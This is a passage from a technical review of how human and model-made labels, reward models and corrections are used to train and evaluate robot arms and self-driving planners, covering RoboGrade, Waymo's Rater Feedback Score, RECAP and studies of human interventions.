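With the smallest training set, choosing by score instead of success alone also raised the success rate from 91.4 to 95.9 per cent. With the largest training set, the difference in harmful runs shrank to about 2 percentage points, and random choice did almost as well as choosing by score. The researchers suggest that variety matters more once data is plentiful. If so, quality labels would be most useful where demonstrations are scarce, as they often are on real robots.

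But the simulator calculated the scores from contact forces and object positions, so the labels in this test contained no human or model mistakes. Labels made from video would miss some collisions, and nobody has shown that they would help as much. Even with better-chosen demonstrations, the best policy caused harm in about 30 per cent of its runs.

### Reward models that score runs

Developers can train a reward model to score thousands of runs. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one to rate the final state in a video from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). They had many successful demonstrations but few failures, so they created failures from the successes. They cut some videos short and paired others with a new instruction, written by a language model, that the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes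 a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.

This produced many of the 45,072 training examples without anyone watching a robot fail. It also means many of the "failures" show competent work, which probably teaches the model little about drops and collisions. Because the scale rates only the final state, the robot that dropped a ring and placed it on the second attempt would deserve a full 5.

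*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons between videos. It trains a model to rank a demonstration above a failed attempt, a video of the right task above a video of another task, and a video played forwards above one that partly rewinds. The order in each pair comes from existing labels, not from an annotator comparing the two videos, so the comparisons add no new information about what people prefer.

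Liang and colleagues tested how well models ranked failed, mediocre and successful runs in unfamiliar scenes, using a correlation that is 1 when every pair is in the right order. A version of Robometer trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed runs as well raised it to 0.64. The larger RoboReward model scored 0.47. In one video, a robot drops a marker on the way to a pen holder. Robometer's estimate of progress falls sharply at that point, while RoboReward's stays high. RoboReward also often gave its top score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object.

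Robometer has its own blind spot. In a successful demonstration, its training target rises evenly with time, so the halfway frame counts as 50 per cent progress even if the robot is fumbling at that moment. This may explain a result from RoboGrade, where one person ranked 10 to 15 runs for each of three tasks:

| Ranking method | Correlation with the person's ranking, all runs | Successful runs only |
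|---|---|---|
| RoboGrade's score | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Robometer | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| RoboReward | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Number of retries | 0.19 | 0.78 |

Among successful runs, the number of retries matched this person's ranking better than either reward model or the full score did. With one person and three tasks, the exact numbers mean little, but they are consistent with the reward models' training, which included no labels for retries.

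Errors like these carry over into training. Lee and colleagues trained a robot to put a toy monkey on a towel. It succeeded in 75 per cent of trials when a person's success labels were used as the reward and in 50 per cent when RoboReward's scores were used.

### Who makes the labels now

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model, made RoboGrade's first labels. It wrote a checklist of milestones for each group of similar runs, then labelled every run from the camera images. It requested extra frames for 60 per cent of the runs and close-ups for 30 per cent.

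People reviewed 1,156 of the runs, about half. The researchers selected 756 of these because the model's output was uncertain, its label contradicted the original source's, or its judgment about completion didn't fit the milestones. They picked the other 400 at random from the remaining runs.

Other models did much worse at reproducing the finished labels. Navasardyan and colleagues tested eleven, excluding OpenAI's because GPT-6.1 Sol might share their tendencies. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got the score exactly right in 58.0 per cent of runs. It judged completion well, with 89.7 per cent accuracy when successes and failures are weighted equally. But it correctly classified only about a third of the 132 runs with severe harm and about a third of the 279 with three or more retries.

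These results don't show that GPT-6.1 Sol is a better judge than Claude Opus 5.5. The answer key started out as GPT-6.1 Sol's labels, and half of it was never checked. Claude Opus 5.5 also received only 32 frames per camera, with no way to get more, so some of the events it missed may not have been in those frames.

A vote among models would not solve the problem either. The five best judges were all wrong on 63 of the 132 runs with severe harm, so their mistakes are far from independent. Their combined verdicts on completion, harm and retries were worse than those of Claude Opus 5.5 alone.

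Model scores can still be good enough for ranking policies. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned videos of real robots into simulated scenes and ran six policies in them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of runs 8,749 times, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro separately scored each run's progress. Both methods ranked the six policies in the same order.

But averaging over many runs hides errors in the scores of individual runs. One policy earned a high score in some scenes by slowly lowering its arm onto the workbench, where the target object happened to be in the way. The researchers had also told Gemini to ignore minor disturbance to other objects, so a small bump could not lower a run's score. These problems may not matter to a developer choosing between policies, but they do matter to one who trains a robot on each run's score, because the robot could learn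 to repeat the lucky movement.

### What human review catches and what it may pass

Reviewers corrected many of RoboGrade's labels. Among the 756 suspicious runs, the final label differed from the model's on completion in 27 per cent of runs, on severity of harm in 18 per cent, and on the number of retries in 11 per cent. In the random sample of 400, reviewers changed at least one label in 10 per cent of runs. If the same rate holds for the 1,145 runs that nobody reviewed, about 115 of them contain a label that a reviewer would have changed.

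The true number could be higher, since reviewers could see the model's labels while they worked. A wrong verdict on completion is fairly easy to catch, because the final frames usually show whether the ring is in place. A missing collision is much harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice a brief event that isn't on the list, and the people who compared pairs of videos sometimes overlooked such events. The selection rules don't help much either. If the model confidently misses a bump in a successful run and the original source has no label for harm, nothing marks the run as suspicious.

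This might be one reason reviewers corrected so few retry counts, given how badly the other models did on retries. Other possible reasons are that GPT-6.1 Sol could look at extra frames and that the selection rules favoured runs with doubtful completion labels.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people tagged text excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Those who saw a language model's suggestions tended to adopt them, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. They were more confident than people without suggestions, but no faster. When the researchers evaluated the model against labels made with its suggestions, its measured performance rose, although the model had not changed.

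The effect on robot labels may be smaller, because whether a ring fell is less open to interpretation than the themes in a conversation. It is more likely to matter when labelers judge how severe a spill was, or whether a second movement towards an object was a new attempt or a small correction.

A simple precaution is to hide the model's answer until reviewers have made their own judgement. Annotators did this in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels for text in several languages, and the model's answers then helped them find examples they had missed. For robots, a reviewer could mark every drop and retry, compare the list with the model's, and rewatch the video wherever the two differ. This takes longer than approving finished labels, but developers could do it for a random sample to estimate how many events ordinary review misses.

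In another RoboArena comparison, both robots took an object out of a bowl and earned full scores, and even a careful reviewer would correctly pass both runs. The evaluator preferred the robot that put the object on the table beside the bowl, because that was more natural.

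## Human scores for driving trajectories

People can judge a robot arm partly by its result, such as a cup on a shelf. Driving decisions are often harder to judge this way, because most paths a car could take over the next five seconds leave it undamaged and a little further down the road. Developers have therefore usually judged a planned path by its distance from the one a human driver took in the same scene. As an alternative, Waymo has had annotators score several paths for each scene.

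### Several good paths and one recording

The standard distance measure, average displacement error, is the mean distance between the car's planned and recorded positions at the same moments. Suppose a large box is lying in the lane, and the recorded driver passed 1.5 metres to the left of its centre. A plan that passes 1.5 metres to the right is 3 metres from the recording at the box, while a plan that takes the car into the centre of the box is only 1.5 metres away, so it scores better.

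Imitation can lead to the same mistake. If half the drivers in the training data pass on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average squared distance from theirs goes through the box. Some planners avoid this by proposing several paths and comparing only the closest one with the recording. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, point out that the other feasible paths then have no target and no score for quality. Their system creates thousands of variations of each recorded path, simulates them in the recorded traffic, and scores them with rules for factors such as collisions, progress and comfort.

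Such rules require the position of every obstacle. In *WOD-E2E*, the paper that introduced Waymo's dataset, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a flock of birds on the road, whose positions are hard to label. They also note that rules usually penalise a car heavily for leaving the road, even when putting two wheels on the verge is a reasonable response to an emergency. A person watching the video can take both the birds and the emergency into account.

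### How Waymo's annotators score a path

The dataset contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, chosen because something unusual happens in them. In a trial of the selection method, software searched logs covering 6.4 million miles and picked out about 0.1 per cent. People then rejected roughly 70 per cent of those, leaving 0.03 per cent of the original driving. Waymo sorts the segments into eleven categories, such as cyclists, debris and vehicles cutting in. Its criteria for the construction category include uniformed people directing traffic, so the dataset can contain scenes similar to the worker waving a car through a closed lane.

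Waymo provides 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Only the validation and test segments have human scores, and the test scores are secret.

An annotator first watches the whole segment to work out what the car should do. They then mark the critical moment, the earliest frame where the reason for that action is visible in the camera images, and briefly explain their choice. According to the instructions, the car should already have begun to respond in this frame, for example by braking. This may reveal part of the answer to a model being tested, because the model also receives the car's movement over the previous four seconds.

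Next, a motion-prediction model generates up to 64 paths that the car could take from that moment. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and passes a varied selection, usually fewer than 12, to the annotator, who picks three. At least one must show appropriate behaviour, while the others should represent different decisions and may be worse. Annotators can score only paths that the model generated, so if none crosses the closed lane, they can't give that option a 10.

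Each of the three paths starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault:

| Criterion | What counts as a fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision, near miss or other unsafe situation | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law, including those on emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking | Braking that is unnecessary, sudden or too cautious | 1 |
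| Efficiency | Hesitating, changing lanes needlessly or overreacting to something distant | 1 |

A path with one fault under every heading scores 2, and annotators may deduct more when several faults occur together. By these rules, a path whose only fault is a near miss scores 8. A path that brakes needlessly and then hesitates also scores 8, although few passengers would think the two equally bad. Waymo treats 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible path, so the near miss would pass. Annotators may well be stricter in practice, but a developer who sees only the 8 can't tell which kind of fault lowered the score.

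### The Rater Feedback Score

A model's plan will rarely match one of the three rated paths exactly. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score therefore gives a plan credit for being close to a path that annotators liked. It compares positions 3 and 5 seconds after the critical moment. At each time $t$, the plan earns

$$\max_i \; s_i \times 0.1^{\max(e_i - 1,\; 0)}, \qquad e_i = \max\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

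Here $s_i$ is the annotator's score for path $i$. The plan's distance from that path is $\Delta_{\text{long}}$ along the direction of travel and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ sideways, and each $\tau$ is the distance that the score tolerates:

| Time | Sideways limit | Lengthwise limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

These limits apply in full when the rated path starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more. They shrink at lower speeds, down to half for a path that starts below 1.4 metres per second. The score for the scene is the average of the results at 3 and 5 seconds, with a minimum of 4.

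For example, a plan at full speed scaling might be close to only one path, which has a score of 8. The plan keeps pace with that path but is 1.1 metres to one side of it after 3 seconds and 1.8 metres after 5.

$$8 \times 0.1^{1.1/1.0 - 1} \approx 6.35 \qquad\qquad 8 \times 0.1^{0} = 8$$

The average is about 7.2. The penalty grows quickly outside the limits, and a plan at twice the limit gets a tenth of the path's score.

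A plan within the limits loses no marks, even where a few metres matter. On a fast road, a plan can be 7 metres ahead of the rated path after 5 seconds and still get full marks, even if that puts the car on a pedestrian crossing.

At low speeds the limits can instead be too strict. Suppose the car is waiting at the roadworks and the annotator gives 10 to crossing the closed lane slowly. Another plan crosses the same way but sets off later, so it is 3 metres behind at both 3 and 5 seconds. That exceeds the halved limit of 2 metres at 3 seconds but is within the limit of 3.6 metres at 5 seconds. Ignoring the other rated paths, the plan scores about 6.6, although a driver does nothing wrong by waiting a moment to be sure of the gesture.

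A plan that is far from all three paths gets the floor of 4. This is partly reasonable, because nobody has judged such a plan and it might be fine. But in one of the paper's examples, a model turns right when every rated path turns left, and it also gets 4. A plan that closely follows a path an annotator scored 0 gets 4 too, so the floor gives the same score to plans that nobody judged and plans that an annotator judged to be terrible.

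The official result averages the scores within each of the eleven categories, then averages across categories, so that rare kinds of scene count as much as common ones. Averages on this scale can hide low scores. A model that scores 10 in two-thirds of its scenes and 4 in the rest gets the same overall result, 8, as a model that scores 8 in every scene.

### What the benchmark results show

Xu and colleagues tested the score on versions of one driving model that should have been increasingly capable. The baseline scored 7.14. Training on the rare scenes raised this to 7.22, images from several cameras to 7.30, and sampling several plans to 7.39. The scores rose in the expected order, which is encouraging, but the total rise was only a quarter of a point on a scale from 4 to 10. A more direct check would compare the formula's scores with annotators' scores for the models' own plans. Xu and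 colleagues also don't report how often two annotators score the same path alike. Betschinske and Peters's three engineers often disagreed about whether a car was right to brake, which is a simpler judgment.

Among 19 systems that other teams submitted, the Rater Feedback Score was only loosely related to distance from the recorded path. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but a lower score than most. HMVLM had a larger distance error than many others but one of the higher scores. Both measures did improve together in *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where a change to how a planner learns from images raised its score from 7.71 to 8.00 and cut its distance error over 5 seconds by 10 per cent. Distance therefore seems a reasonable guide to whether a change to one system has helped, but a poor way to rank different systems.

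Training on human scores should help if they capture something that distance misses. Xu and colleagues support this by comparing two models built on versions of the same language model, Qwen2.5. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward. The model proposes eight paths for a scene, and training shifts it towards those that score above the group's average. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method but rewarded closeness to the recorded path, because so few scenes had human scores. Poutine scored 7.986 on the secret test and AutoVLA scored 7.556. Xu and colleagues name the reward as the major reason Poutine gained more from this kind of training.

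Poutine's results suggest that the reward explains little of the gap between the two models. Poutine reached 7.91 before any training on human scores, and that training added about 0.08, while the gap to AutoVLA is 0.43. The models also learned from different recordings. Both used Waymo's, but Poutine added 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan, and AutoVLA added two other datasets, nuPlan and nuScenes. When Rowe and colleagues left out the Japanese recordings, Poutine's validation score before the training on human scores fell from 8.12 to 7.95, a bigger change than the one from the human-scored reward. AutoVLA also got its best Rater Feedback Score after training with the distance-based reward. Only training one model twice, once with each reward, could show how much the human scores add.

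Rowe and colleagues also scored the path that the recorded car took. It averaged 8.13 on the validation scenes, almost the same as Poutine before the final step. This suggests that a good driver would not necessarily average 10. The recorded path may have lost points simply for being too far from the three paths that annotators rated, even if they found no fault with the driving.

Published test scores have since passed 8. *DriveMA* (2026) trained on all 479 scored validation scenes with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward, and reached 8.079. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reached 8.135, the highest published result in October 2026. It left an existing driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, unchanged and trained a small controller that sets how strongly the model's written reasoning influences its plan. *NativeDrive* (2026), from November, scored 7.86 without reinforcement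 learning.

The differences between methods have become very small. Seo and Joa trained their controller on 120 of the scored scenes and tested it on another 358, where it raised the average score from 8.236 to 8.303. About four test scenes changing from 4 to 10 would raise the average by the same amount. Using the 120 scenes to retrain part of the driving model lowered the score to 8.191, which suggests that a model can easily overfit to so few labels.

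### Judging with hindsight

Annotators can move back and forth through the recording and see how each candidate path would fit with what other road users did next. This makes collisions easy to spot, but the driver could not see ahead in this way. Slowing for a pedestrian at the kerb is sensible, but an annotator who sees that the pedestrian never moved may deduct a point for unnecessary braking.

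Suppose pedestrians step out in one of every ten such scenes, and nothing in the images shows which scenes those will be. Suppose also that annotators judge only by the outcome and give 0 to a path that hits someone.

| Plan | Pedestrian stays (9 in 10) | Pedestrian steps out (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Keep going, by the annotators' scores | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
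| Keep going, after the floor of 4 | 10 | 4 | 9.4 |

Slowing down is slightly better by the annotators' own scores. The floor reverses this result, so a policy trained on the Rater Feedback Score would learn to keep going and hit one pedestrian in ten. Each score can look reasonable while the trade-off between them is unacceptable, as with the reward functions that failed the test of comparing a crash with a parked car.

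The real dataset is probably less extreme. Waymo looked for scenes in which something happened, so pedestrians who step out should be more common in the dataset than on the road. Annotators may also allow for what a driver could have known. To measure how much hindsight changes their judgements, researchers could ask them to score a trajectory after seeing the recording only up to the critical moment, then show them the rest and ask them to score it again.

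The other road users in the recording also can't react to a new plan. Suppose the car needs to merge and the recorded driver waited for a van to pass. If a candidate path moves the car in ahead of the van, the recorded van hits it, although a real driver might have slowed to let the car in. Hard braking can also look too dangerous, because the vehicle behind moves as it did when the recorded car didn't brake. It may run into the braking car, and an annotator has to imagine whether its driver would have stopped in time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test is open-loop, and explain that simulating realistic camera images for a closed-loop test would require too much computing.

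Waymo requires at least one path in each scene to score 6 or more. This is useful because developers could learn only what to avoid from a scene with three bad options. But the requirement could also distort the data. Annotators might drop scenes in which the motion-prediction model produced no acceptable path, which would remove some of the hardest cases from the dataset. They might also give a 6 to the best of three poor paths, which would let a model earn a passing score for driving badly.

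### When the reward is also the test

Poutine, *DriveMA* and Seo and Joa's controller were all trained with the same formula that was later used to score them. The test scenes are different and their labels are hidden, so the models can't have memorised them. But the models can still learn behaviour that the formula rewards, such as ignoring a few metres of difference at high speed, and the test would reward it too.

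The floor also limits what this kind of training can teach. If all eight of Poutine's proposals for a scene are far from the rated paths, each scores 4, so none is above average and the model gets no signal about how to improve. This is most likely in the scenes the model handles worst.

Papers define the score differently. Waymo's formula gives a plan the highest value it gets from any rated path, whereas Rowe and colleagues describe a plan as getting the score of its nearest rated path. If a plan is within the limits of a path scored 9 but slightly closer to a path scored 4, it gets a 9 under Waymo's formula and a 4 under Rowe and colleagues' description.

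A closed-loop test would be the obvious independent measure. Seo and Joa ran one in a simulator built from real drives. Their controller completed 262 of 300 scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision, compared with 252 for the unmodified model. But they trained it on distance from the recorded path. The result shows that distance can be a useful reward after all, but it doesn't show whether a controller trained on human scores would also crash less.

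### How passengers want to be driven

Waymo's criteria describe what a careful observer would want from a car. Except for sudden braking, they do not cover passenger comfort, which annotators looking at a screen could not feel anyway. Passengers may want something else, and researchers have asked them in several studies.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want a car to drive the way they do, using 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a route themselves. In a later session, they rode through parts of it as passengers in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks so that nobody would recognise their own driving.

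The students tended to prefer a more defensive driving style than their own. They also tended to believe that the style they preferred was their own, although the style they thought was theirs correlated little with their actual style. This is a problem for imitation, because a person's demonstrations may not show what that person wants as a passenger. Basu and colleagues conclude that developers need other kinds of input, and ratings after a ride are one possibility.

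The group was small and young, and the simulator was a projection screen with a steering wheel and pedals, so nobody felt the car brake. *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022) used a simulator that moves. Its 24 participants rode along a British country road in three styles. Two were replays of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third came from a machine-learning model. Participants rated the defensive replay as the most comfortable overall. Those who scored high on a thrill-seeking questionnaire found the aggressive replay more natural, where "natural" was defined as closest to how they drive themselves. However, each human style came from a single driver, so participants may have been reacting to something about that person's driving other than how cautious it was.

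Other research gives a more mixed picture. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and colleagues (2023) report that earlier studies agree that a car which mimics its driver improves the experience, for instance by making it more comfortable, but that few of them tested whether the benefit depends on the weather or on how much the person trusts the car. Peng and colleagues mention one study in which drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred a replay of their own driving, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster driving of the younger group. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing*, participants preferred an automated system whose lane changes were quite unlike theirs. But that system also required less of them than the alternative, so they may have preferred it for that reason rather than for its lane changes.

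These studies show that how people drive and how they want to be driven are separate questions, though they do not establish one style that everybody wants. Passengers and Waymo's annotators could also disagree. For example, Basu and colleagues counted braking further from an intersection as a sign of defensive driving, but an annotator might deduct a point for it as overly cautious.

### Cars that learn one person's style

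Recent work on personalised driving is still mostly based on how a person drives. For *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 people filled in a questionnaire about their driving and then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The system learns to link each person's answers to how they drove, and training rewards it for driving as that person did. Because it uses the questionnaire, it can also estimate the driving style of someone whose driving it has no data on.

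Ten evaluators compared the system's driving with recordings of four of the drivers and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The system's average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7, while an earlier method's ranged from 3.5 to 6.2. The system did almost as well for the two drivers it had not trained on. This is good evidence that it can copy a driver's style. But nobody asked the drivers whether they would like to ride in a car that drove like them, and if Basu and colleagues are right, many would want it to drive more carefully than they do.

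The system also accepts instructions such as "I'm late for work". A language model turns the instruction into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, a preferred speed, and the smallest acceptable time to a collision. Experts review these settings. This comes closer to asking people how they want to be driven at that moment, but an aggressive instruction lowers the time margin to pedestrians, who have no say in it.

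In the simulator, the car completed 71.6 per cent of routes with conservative instructions and 67.4 per cent with aggressive ones. The effect depended on which driver the car imitated. In emergency-braking scenes, an aggressive instruction lowered the overall driving score from 95 to 84 for one fast driver, but only from 99 to 97 for a more cautious one. The same instruction can therefore be nearly harmless in one owner's car and risky in another's, so a limit on passengers' requests has to apply to the resulting behaviour as well as to the words.

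## Robot experiments with outcome labels and human corrections

Waymo's benchmark scores plans without running them on a car. With a robot arm, researchers can train a policy on people's outcome labels and corrections, run it again on the same task, and count the successes.

### DAgger and HG-DAgger

Researchers first used corrections to stop small errors from accumulating in policies trained by imitation. Suppose a policy has a 1 per cent chance of an error at each step and never recovers from one. It spends about 37 steps off course on average in a 100-step task, and about 114 in a 200-step task. If it always recovered at once, the averages would be 1 step and 2 steps.

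DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, collects the missing data by running the policy and recording the situations it reaches, including those its mistakes lead to. An expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. Developers add these labeled examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) points out that standard DAgger needs an expert to supply the correct action throughout the run. This is awkward on a real robot, because the expert has to specify exact arm movements without controlling the arm. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), published by Michael Kelly and colleagues in 2019, lets the expert decide when to help. The expert watches the robot, takes control when it approaches failure, and hands control back afterwards. The policy then learns to imitate the expert's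 corrections.

Both methods assume that the expert's action is close to the best available. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, notes that later methods that also learn from rewards typically still make this assumption about corrections.

### How RECAP uses a verdict

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published RECAP, a method that combines outcome labels with corrections. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it in *π*0.6* to train a vision-language-action model to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes.

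The robot first attempts the task many times. During some attempts, an expert operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong. Annotators judge each attempt on several quality criteria, and the developers combine these answers into a single label, success or failure. The label determines the reward at each step $t$:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

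$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. With 40 steps left in a successful attempt, the remaining rewards add up to −40, which is the target value for that moment. With 40 steps left in a failed attempt, the target would be −540 if $C_{\text{fail}}$ were 500. The developers then rescale the values to between −1 and 0 so that long and short tasks are comparable.

A value function learns to predict these targets from the camera images and the instruction. The arms receive 50 commands per second, so one verdict on a 200-second attempt can inform 10,000 actions. If attempts often fail after a sleeve has slipped out of the gripper, the value function learns to give that situation a low value.

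Next, RECAP estimates the advantage of each action by comparing the value now with the value 50 steps later:

$$A = (\text{rewards over the next 50 steps}) + V(\text{50 steps later}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here are two made-up cases, using values before rescaling:

| What happens | $V$ now | $V$ 50 steps later | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot folds a sleeve quickly | −400 | −320 | −50 − 320 + 400 = 30 |
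| The sleeve slips from the gripper | −400 | −430 | −50 − 430 + 400 = −80 |

RECAP's advantage can be positive, unlike the optimal advantage, because RECAP compares an action with what usually followed in the data rather than with the best possible action.

The developers mark an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and negative otherwise. They generally set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive, but only about 10 per cent for folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly. A positive mark therefore means that an action was better than most of the robot's other actions, which may have been poor.

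Finally, the policy learns to imitate all the data, including failures, with the mark as an extra text input, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot later works on its own, the developers always supply the positive mark to prompt the kind of action that went better than usual. They can repeat the whole process with new attempts.

Amin and colleagues label every corrective action positive without applying the advantage test, which they call reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. They also warn that taking over from the robot disrupts the task and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. They therefore use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and rely on the robot's own attempts to improve details such as speed.

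The preference for speed comes from the engineers who chose a reward of −1 per step. Annotators contribute to it only when they mark an attempt as a failure for exceeding a time limit. The size of $C_{\text{fail}}$ also determines how much reliability the robot should give up for speed. *ROVE* uses a similar reward with a penalty of 500. By that reward alone, a shortcut that saves 50 steps is worth taking if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk of failure, since 0.1 × 500 = 50. Few people who label an attempt as a success would know that their labels contribute to this trade-off.

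### What improved

Amin and colleagues compared the final policies with the same model trained on demonstrations but not yet on its own attempts. They measured success rate and throughput (successful completions per hour).

| Task and time limit | New attempts used for training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 seconds | 300 per round without corrections, two rounds | Throughput up by about 50%; success above 90% |
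| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Cardboard boxes, 600 seconds | 600 without corrections and 360 with, per round, two rounds | Throughput doubled, after a drop in the first round |

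These are large improvements on tasks that involve cloth, liquids and several stages, but they depended on the learning method. When the researchers gave two older methods the same T-shirt data, neither improved much on the starting policy.

The espresso and varied-laundry results don't show how much the corrections contributed, because the training data always included attempts both with and without them. In the T-shirt task, however, the robot had become almost as fast as the expert, which made it hard to correct, so the researchers used only its own attempts and their outcome labels. Those labels and a reward for speed were enough to improve an already competent policy.

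Annotators also judged which runs succeeded in the final test. An espresso run could not count as a success if the robot made a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee or dropping the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the grounds. The criterion did not clearly rule out knocking a cup against the machine, and RoboGrade's labels show how often successful runs contain smaller mishaps.

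### The shirt collar

An attempt with an ordinary T-shirt succeeded if the robot folded the shirt and stacked it in a corner of the table within the time limit. A shirt folded with its collar facing down could pass. In a separate experiment, Amin and colleagues required the collar to be centred and facing up. They used a single orange T-shirt and always laid it flat in a position from which the starting policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy met the stricter criterion 97 per cent of the time.

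The paper's main text describes this result as learning without any interventions, but an appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same experiment, along with about 1,000 autonomous ones. It is therefore unclear whether the robot learned to turn the collar up from outcome labels alone.

Either way, the preference for collars facing up, which the ordinary criterion left out, shaped the robot's behaviour once someone added it to the definition of success. A person, not the learning algorithm, had to notice the collar, decide that it mattered and have every attempt judged accordingly. If the same household also disliked creases across a printed logo, training would not discourage them until someone added that to the definition too.

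Adding a criterion also takes robot time. At up to 200 seconds each, 1,200 attempts take as much as 67 hours, plus the time someone needs to lay the shirt out again. That is practical for a company fixing one known fault in thousands of robots, but much less so for an owner with a dozen small preferences, unless later robots learn from far fewer attempts.

### When people step in

Interventions seem to avoid this problem, because a person can take over without first putting into words what they dislike. How much developers can learn from interventions depends on when people step in and what they do next.

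Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, as they supervised a simulated robot arm. Each person supervised the robot while it learned three tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a separate reference policy and value function for each task to estimate how good any situation or action was.

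When the real participants took over, the robot's progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed, but its current actions were about as good as at other times, according to the reference estimates. People seem to have tolerated single poor actions and lost patience when the robot stopped making progress. Many simulated supervisors instead step in when the robot's current action is bad enough.

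Methods that penalise whatever the robot did just before an intervention can penalise the wrong action. If the robot grasps a peg at a bad angle and then spends several seconds failing to insert it, the person may not take over until the last push. The method would then penalise that push instead of the grasp that caused the trouble.

Stalled progress explains only part of people's behaviour. When Teegavarapu and colleagues tested a model that used it to predict interventions in data they had held back, the model caught 61 per cent of the interventions, but only 17.5 per cent of those it predicted actually happened. A model based on the quality of the current action caught 45 per cent, and 11 per cent of its predicted interventions happened. The result may partly reflect the task, because participants were supposed to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress. Someone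 with a robot at home might intervene because it was noisy or had picked up the wrong person's mug.

### How good the corrections are

The participants' corrections were often poor by the same reference estimates. The human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. The lowest rate is hardly better than picking one of the two actions at random.

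The researchers also estimated how long the robot would need to finish after each action. The estimated time after the average action in a correction was 3.16 times as long as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. Taking over halfway through a task therefore seems to be harder than doing it from the start. About 30 per cent of the interventions left the robot further from finishing than before.

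These estimates probably somewhat understate how well people did, because they count only the time to the goal. A person who backs away from a shaky grasp to try a safer one loses time at first. The reference policy may also use one solution, such as grasping from the left, while the person is working towards an equally good grasp from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues think such differences explain why people's corrections diverged from what the robots eventually learned.

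Still, the results show that people familiar with robot control can give bad corrections, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that marks every correction positive. They don't show how many of RECAP's marks were wrong, since Physical Intelligence used expert operators and different equipment.

Corrections are even harder to give on humanoid robots. In the *ROVE* experiments, operators wore motion-capture equipment and a virtual-reality headset, and before taking over they had to match their body and hands to the robot's pose as closely as possible. Even skilled operators then often hesitated, pulled a hand back or spent time adjusting. A policy trained on this data with HG-DAgger succeeded less often than one trained only on demonstrations. It also often moved hesitantly, because it had copied the operators' difficulty with the controls along with their corrections.

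Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one on a task in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. After an hour of training, HG-DAgger's policies averaged 63 per cent success, but the confidence interval reached as low as 40 per cent. The researchers' own method, SiLRI, stayed at around 74 per cent and varied less. This is only weak evidence about how much skill matters, because the comparison used one operator of each kind, one task and one training run per operator.

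### Learning from imperfect corrections

Human corrections can be useful but unreliable, so developers need a way to decide how much to trust them. SiLRI estimates how much the human actions vary in each situation. It keeps the policy close to those actions where they vary little and otherwise uses the reward to guide the policy.

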